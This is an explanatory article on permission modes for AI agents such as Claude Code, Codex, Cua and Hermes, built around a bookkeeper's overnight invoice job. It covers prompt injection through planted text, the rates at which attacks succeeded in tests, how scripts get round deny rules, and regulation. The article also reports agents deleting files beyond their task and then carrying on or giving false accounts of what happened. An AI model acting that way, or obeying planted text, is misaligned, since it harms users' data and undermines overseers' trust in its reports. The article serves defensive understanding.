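Codex loses more protection in Full Access, which removes its sandbox along with the prompts. The setting also switches web search from an index that OpenAI maintains to live pages, so the agent is more likely to meet planted text. OpenAI's ban on automating terminal apps adds little protection, since the agent can run any shell command directly.

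A user who only wants to stop the prompts can keep the sandbox. Codex has a separate "never ask" setting that works with every level of sandboxing, and the agent does what it can within the sandbox's limits.

To bypass approvals in Cua, the user must choose unrestricted mode and pass the `--dangerously-bypass-approvals` flag. Fixed prohibitions and policy files still apply, and the user can add a manifest to block anything it doesn't list.

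Hermes's YOLO setting also uses Cua's unrestricted mode, but without the manifest. Nous Research says the tool itself has some fixed blocks, including on the keyboard shortcuts for emptying the bin and logging out, but these may not cover the menu items that do the same things. Hermes also instructs the model not to type passwords or obey text in screenshots, which helps only if the model follows the instruction.

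Anthropic's Chrome extension has a similar setting, "Skip all approvals", in which nothing automatically checks Claude's actions. Anthropic says Claude still needs explicit permission to grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information, and must never make purchases, create accounts or carry out instructions from web content. The company does not say how it enforces each rule. A runtime could recognise many purchase pages, but recognising an instruction from web content takes judgement. If the model makes that judgement, planted text that misleads the model also defeats the ban on following such instructions.

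Suppose the bookkeeper runs the invoice job in one of the four modes in the table, and the planted text causes the agent to email the accounts to a stranger. By default, nothing in the agent product would stop the message. The remaining checks mostly cover deletion and the agent's own controls. To block a destination, the bookkeeper would have to add a deny rule, a policy or a manifest, where the product supports one.

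### Allow-rules that amount to a bypass

Users can get much the same result as bypass mode by pre-approving shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had pre-approved some, and about 97% of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

The share of users with a shell rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This figure combines the two, although "don't ask again" can be much narrower than bypass mode.

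If the user has pre-approved all Python scripts, the agent can write a script that edits a file without a prompt, even though Claude Code may still ask before making the same edit with its own editing tool. A session with such a broad allow-rule can therefore look more supervised than it is. Auto mode suspends these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found similar gaps across 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 77 reports, policies on an agent's built-in tools did not cover the shell, so the agent could use the shell to do what the policy denied. In 52, a filter checked a command's text rather than its effect on files. Deny rules, one of the few protections left in Claude Code's bypass mode, have the same weakness. A rule against one deletion command does not stop a script that deletes the same file another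 way.

### How often attacks succeed without checks

If the product no longer checks actions, resistance to planted text depends mainly on the model. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to measure this resistance in Anthropic's models and one of OpenAI's, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted text 10 times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft, fraud or stolen credentials.

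| Attack success rate | Recent Claude models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | 0.09% on average | 19.03% |
| Automated reviewer | 0% | 5.83% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks in 720 attempts in Full Access and 42 with Auto-review, so about 70% fewer attacks succeeded with the reviewer. The Claude models tested with the reviewer were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If the bypass average covers the same three models, 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The difference between two successes in bypass mode and none in auto mode is too small to show that auto mode protected Claude from these attacks.

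Claude with no checks also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of mode in this test. This suggests that an agent's settings alone are not enough to judge its safety, though one of the two competitors paid for the test.

Some features of the test limit that conflict of interest. Anthropic did not see the scenarios, and Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those reported. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on other Claude models than on another company's, which would make the result for GPT-5.6 Sol more striking. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. Attacks tuned directly against Opus 5 would probably succeed more often than the reported 0.09%.

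The test also left out some protections that real users have. Both agents used the same simple browser tools, built by Trajectory Labs, instead of the two companies' Chrome extensions, which have their own safeguards. Anthropic therefore advises reading the results as a measure of the underlying model. It also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, and that this version could change the results.

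In OpenAI's own tests, prompt-injection attacks seldom worked on GPT-5.6 when they arrived directly in chat but worked more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Most planted text reaches an unattended agent by that second route.

Other results also show that Claude is strongly resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in this area than in any other in its tests of agent safety. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5.

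Newer models have replaced several of these. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic released the models described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. The July rates should not be assumed to apply to either company's newer models. OpenAI's card also cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies to a 0% attack rate.

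### What 0.09% means over a thousand attacks

A small chance of failure grows with repetition. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0009 and *n* = 1,000, this gives about 59%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, it would take four attacks to pass 50% in Full Access and 12 with Auto-review.

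The 59% estimate is shaky even if the formula is right, because it uses a rate calculated from only two successes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.33%, which would put the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attacks between about 10% and 96%.

An agent would also have to read far more than 1,000 pages to encounter 1,000 attacks. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reads 20 invoices a night and one in 500 contains planted instructions. The agent would take about 68 years to encounter 1,000 attacks, but a service running the same job for 100,000 customers would encounter 4,000 in a single night. A risk that one user could reasonably ignore may therefore be almost certain to materialise for the company that supplies the agent.

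The larger problem is that real attacks are not independent. In Anthropic's tests of an older model, Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200. Evidently, some attacks worked quickly while others kept failing however often the testers tried them.

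So 1,000 copies of an attack the model always resists are no more dangerous than one, but an average can also hide an attack that works well. If both of the successes against Claude came from the same scenario and the same model, that attack worked in two of its ten tries. An attacker who found it would have no reason to use the other 71. Ten encounters with it would give about an 89% chance of at least one success, again assuming repeated tries are independent.

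The risk also depends on where the agent works. In a restricted coding environment, the same type of attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. In the graphical interface, safeguards only reduced the chance of an attack succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A figure from an agent that edits code is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a bookkeeper whose agent works by reading the screen.

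### Damage without an attacker

A model that resisted every attack could still delete the accounts by mistake. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model chose an action that did not match the user's intention. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In another case, a command with misplaced quotation marks wiped an entire drive.

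Automatic approval contributed to the incidents in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Comparing this with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode doesn't show that the mode adds little risk, because the two groups don't match. The reports cover 13 agent products between February 2024 and March 2026, and people post about disasters rather than ordinary sessions. The study shows what can go wrong when nobody checks an action, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

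Some data was unrecoverable in 40% of the study's reports where the outcome was known. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%. An agent's claim that an unattended run went well is therefore poor evidence that the files are intact.

In 42% of the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, damage also spread beyond the agent's working folder to system files, the user's other files, or secrets such as passwords. A backup of the invoice folder alone would not have covered those cases.

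YoloFS, a research system that sits between the agent and the computer's files, makes file changes reversible instead of asking the user about each one in advance. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate store and leaves the original alone. After each command, the agent sees which files the command affected and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the net changes, and only the user can make them permanent.

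Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the change looked like part of the task, but YoloFS still held it for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS.

This would suit an overnight job better than prompts do, at least for changes to files. If the agent overwrote last month's accounts, the bookkeeper would find the proposed change in the morning and could discard it. But a secret can't be taken back once it's disclosed, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads a sensitive file, and someone still has to answer during the night. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, and it can't hold back an email or a click on a website.

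### Where bypass mode is defensible

Vendors broadly agree that these modes belong mainly in isolated or disposable environments. Anthropic says to use `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments "without internet access", and its table of common setups lists isolation as required for fully unattended runs. Cua reserves unrestricted mode for disposable or fully trusted machines. Nous Research recommends a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own system and files), or accounts and data "whose full compromise you accept".

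That advice combines three conditions, and each limits a different loss.

A disposable machine limits the damage an agent can do to files. If the agent wipes the disk, the user restores a clean copy. This works only if the machine shares no writable folders with the user's real computer, since restoring the machine would not undo changes to those folders.

Keeping valuable accounts off the machine limits what the agent can do in the user's name. A virtual machine signed in to the firm's bank protects the bookkeeper's disk but not the bank account. The agent's own login is also a valuable account. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with Full Access in a container, an isolated environment for running programs, a malicious project can steal anything inside it, including Codex's credentials. It therefore advises using this setup only with trusted projects.

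Limiting network access makes it harder to send stolen data out. A complete block is rarely practical for an agent whose model runs on a vendor's servers, so the user needs a short list of permitted hosts. The firewall in OpenAI's example container uses such a list. Codex also has rules for permitted domains, but these work through its sandbox, so a user in Full Access cannot count on them. A list of permitted hosts won't stop data theft if it includes a site where an attacker can collect what the agent posts.

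Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for missing another. On a machine with no accounts but unrestricted internet access, the agent can still leak any files the user copied there, and could attack other computers. Behind a strict firewall, it can still destroy the user's real files if they are on the machine. The safest jobs, such as testing a public program on a machine that the user deletes afterwards, need neither internet access nor the user's real files.

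The invoice job, as the bookkeeper first set it up, fails all three conditions. It runs on an everyday computer, in a browser signed in to the bank and email, with access to the whole internet.

The bookkeeper could rebuild it to come close. The agent would run in a virtual machine signed in only to the supplier's portal, through an account that can read invoices but change nothing. A firewall outside the virtual machine would allow connections only to the portal and the model's servers. The agent would leave its spreadsheet in an output folder, and the bookkeeper would check it before copying it to the real accounts. The virtual machine would return to its original state every morning.

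An agent running without approval checks on this machine could still misread an amount or copy a false bank account number from an invoice. It could also alter any invoices and totals stored there. It could not open the firm's email or overwrite last month's accounts, because neither would be on the machine.

Switching off consent would save the bookkeeper less work than it seems. The bookkeeper still has to decide which site the agent may visit, what it may do there and where it may leave its work in order to configure the firewall, the portal account and the output folder. A manifest requires the same decisions, but here the firewall and the virtual machine enforce them, including on programs that never pass through Cua's driver.

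## Who chooses the mode, and who answers for the result?

The bookkeeper may not have chosen how the invoice agent gets permission. The vendor sets a default, an employer can override it, and whoever schedules the nightly task decides how the agent starts. If the accounts leak during a nightly run, the bookkeeper may have to answer for a mode that somebody else selected.

### Who can set the mode

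The vendor makes the first choice by setting the product's defaults, which cover more than prompts. UiPath's *Security overview* recommends that Delegate, the company's desktop agent, ask before it changes anything. But the operating-system sandbox for commands that Delegate runs is off by default on new installations, so a user who follows only the advice about prompts has no sandbox.

An employer can replace the vendor's choices. UiPath lets administrators set and lock every control that its overview describes. In Claude Code, administrators can choose the mode in which sessions start or turn auto mode off. They can also add actions that auto mode must refuse even when an employee asks for them. According to Anthropic, the healthcare company Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so the company no longer relies on handwritten lists of permitted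 commands. Everyone there now starts with the same protection, but a model now judges some of the commands that the lists used to cover.

The user chooses the mode within the limits the employer sets. With a runtime such as Cua's, whoever launches the program makes that choice. If an IT contractor wrote the bookkeeper's nightly task, the contractor chose the mode, and anyone who can edit the task can change the mode.

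The agent should not be able to choose its own mode. If it could, planted text might get it to switch off the manifest that protects the accounts. Delegate therefore keeps its permissions in an encrypted file, separate from the ordinary settings file, and only the settings window can change them. An agent that controls the mouse might still open that window and change them, so encryption needs to be combined with a ban on the agent operating its own app, like the one OpenAI has for Codex.

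### A new default in August

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, citing its experiment with paid testers among other evidence. People who had never set a mode got a notice in the product. Those who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch, and pinned defaults did not change.

Anthropic kept auto mode optional on its Enterprise plan, its API and other companies' cloud platforms to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for those customers within about a month. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team. It also said that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched, which implies that at least some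 had not yet done so.

Suppose the bookkeeper runs the invoice job in Claude Code and has never opened the settings. Before the change, the job would stop at the first prompt and wait until morning. Afterwards, a second model answers most of the prompts and the job can run all night, although the bookkeeper never decided to let a model give the approvals.

The default also applies Anthropic's rules about what is too dangerous. For example, auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user requests it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These rules affect ordinary work fairly often. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one denial.

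Whether the new default makes someone safer depends on what they did before. It removes a check for people who read every prompt carefully and adds one for people who approved everything. People who use bypass mode have the most to gain, but many of them had set that mode as their default, so the new default applies to them only if they accept the one-time offer.

Anthropic made the change partly for safety and partly so that Claude could work for longer without interruption. It reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the busiest users adopted the mode first.

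### Websites that never agreed

The supplier had no part in any of these choices, and its portal may treat the agent's clicks as the bookkeeper's own. OpenAI therefore advises users to review website actions as if they were taking those actions themselves. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at the US standards agency, explains that a business that deals with consumers may struggle to distinguish an agent from a person, especially if the agent has the person's login.

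Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose that sites publish their own rules in a file called `agent-permissions.json`. They model it on robots.txt, the file that tells search engines' crawlers which pages to skip. An agent looks for the new file at a standard address on the site or follows a link from the page. Each rule names an action and a page element, and states whether agents may perform that action. The supplier might publish this one:

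```json
{
  "verb": "submit_form",
  "selector": "#bank-details",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The file can let an agent submit the form that changes a customer's bank details only after a person confirms. Other conditions can limit how often an agent acts. The file can also include plain-language instructions, such as a ban on messaging other users, and direct agents to a structured interface the site prefers.

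Although both are called manifests, this file and the bookkeeper's session manifest do different jobs.

| | Session manifest | `agent-permissions.json` |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The user or employer | The website |
| What it covers | One session's tools, apps, files and sites | Any agent's actions on one site |
| Who enforces it | The runtime | The agent's software, if its developer chooses to |
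| Can it require a person's confirmation? | No, in Cua's format | Yes |

An agent that respects both the user's manifest and the site's file can do only what both allow. The bookkeeper's portal manifest permits every click on the site, but the supplier's rule would still stop the agent from changing the bank details overnight, when nobody can confirm the change. A site's file must also never add anything to the user's manifest. Marro and colleagues warn that a malicious site could plant instructions in the file, and advise developers to treat its contents as untrusted.

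The proposal deliberately omits enforcement, which keeps it simple enough for small sites. Marro and colleagues built a Python library that can check the rules about page elements before a click reaches the browser, but the instructions in ordinary language depend on the model following them. The researchers expect mainstream developers to comply, as the main search engines do with robots.txt, though they acknowledge that companies scraping data often ignore that file.

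They also hope that sites will block only the agents that break the rules, rather than all agents. This would be difficult with an agent in the bookkeeper's own browser, because the site might not be able to tell whether the agent or the bookkeeper broke a rule.

### What official guidance recommends

The strictest advice comes from six national cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that a person approve any high-impact action before it happens.

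An approval prompt can meet that last requirement if the system's designer or operator has decided when it appears. The guidance says the agent should not decide this. Google's agent in Chrome fits the guidance poorly where it uses a model to determine which steps are consequential enough to need a prompt.

A manifest fits much of the agencies' advice, which includes a list of approved tools and "declarative safety contracts" that agents cannot override. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Cua checks every call, but against a list set at launch. The guidance does not settle whether approving a manifest in the evening counts as approving a deletion at 2 a.m., so an organisation that wants to be sure of following the guidance should leave high-impact actions out of the manifest.

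Using bypass mode on an everyday computer conflicts with the agencies' advice. Using it on a disposable machine with no valuable accounts or data might not, since the agent's access would be narrow in any mode. Automated review is partly consistent with the advice. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and want a person to approve as well when the stakes are high.

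The guidance lists "network egress", meaning data leaving the network, among the actions that may need a human checkpoint. This recommendation is hard to apply to a browser agent. The invoice agent sends out a request every time it opens a page, so a literal reading would require a prompt for every page.

Singapore's advice allows more autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and communications regulator, IMDA, accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments, sending messages and permanently deleting data. If the approver is unreachable, the system should deny the action, so a prompt that waits and then proceeds without an answer would not meet the recommendation.

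IMDA also says an agent's authority should be limited to what the task needs, last for a set time or session, and not be transferable. That comes close to describing a session manifest. But a manifest that permits payments would lack the separate approval the framework recommends for them.

The framework includes an arrangement in which the agent runs without approvals and a person observes, perhaps by auditing its actions afterwards. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos lets an agent handle 60% of its IT tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%.

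Dayos classes password resets and access requests as low in severity and fully reversible, which seems optimistic. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it again will not undo what the impostor has already read. The person who filed the ticket also confirms the agent's proposal, so the confirmation step offers no protection if that person is the impostor.

IMDA is more cautious about personal assistants that run on a user's own machine. In advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it recommends against installing such agents on a main work computer that holds sensitive data or leaving them unsupervised for long periods. The bookkeeper's original setup for the invoice job goes against both recommendations.

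NIST has mostly asked questions so far. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to limit an agent to the minimum access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Anyone who writes a manifest faces the same problem. They also asked how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. The project proposed in the draft would begin with businesses and might cover individuals' agents later.

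The project has not yet produced a standard. NCCoE, the NIST centre running it, has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".) NIST is also still developing a set of security controls for AI systems.

The staff post gives a clearer idea of where this work may lead. It compares approval fatigue to attacks that flood someone's phone with login requests until they approve one. It mentions approved "flight plans" for agents, which resemble manifests, as one way to ask for approval less often, but doesn't specify what would enforce them. It also criticises giving an agent the user's own local account, and suggests confining local agents to a sandbox or similar restricted environment. That advice would apply in any mode, so it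 neither approves nor forbids bypass mode.

### The EU's later deadline

The EU's AI Act, unlike the guidance above, is binding law. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules on prohibited practices and AI literacy already apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so it covers fewer agents than the guidance does. Stand-alone high-risk systems work in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary. Using an agent to rank job applicants would probably qualify as high-risk, though using the same agent to copy invoice totals into a spreadsheet normally would not.

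Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* records that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

The article requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to stop the system safely, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. The article mentions this risk particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. An agent does something similar when it explains why its action deserves approval.

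An approval prompt gives the overseer a chance to intervene, but a prompt that people approve by habit would be weak evidence of effective oversight under Article 14. The article sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that an overseer must catch. A manifest sets the agent's limits in advance, so the overseer would probably also need a way to monitor and stop the agent. Bypass mode with nobody watching would be the hardest to defend. However, Article 14 was not written with these three designs in mind, and it does not specify whether someone must watch throughout an overnight run or only be able to step in.

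### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the invoice agent leaks the accounts. The vendor chose the default, the employer approved it, a contractor wrote the nightly task, and the planted text came from the supplier's portal. IMDA says the organisation deploying an agent and the people overseeing it remain accountable for what it does. It also advises organisations to settle security and data-protection obligations in their contracts with vendors. This governance advice does not determine who would have to pay for the loss.

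The Amazon case does not settle that either, because the appeals court was considering computer hacking laws, not who is responsible when an agent orders the wrong goods or sends data to a stranger. The court's view that the user accesses the site through the agent does not by itself make the user responsible for whatever the agent does there.

Any dispute would depend on records, and if the agent uses the bookkeeper's login, the portal's log would show its every click as the bookkeeper's. The joint guidance gives a hypothetical example of a similar problem, in which an attacker uses a purchasing agent's excessive access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted identity, which delays detection.

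IMDA and NIST both recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or organisation responsible for it. For the invoice job, this could be a separate portal account that can only read invoices. The account would also show which actions were the agent's.

The firm should also record which mode each run used, who chose it and which version of the manifest was in force. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents have no write access to logs. An agent running under the bookkeeper's everyday account might be able to alter any record stored there, so the firm should keep these records elsewhere.
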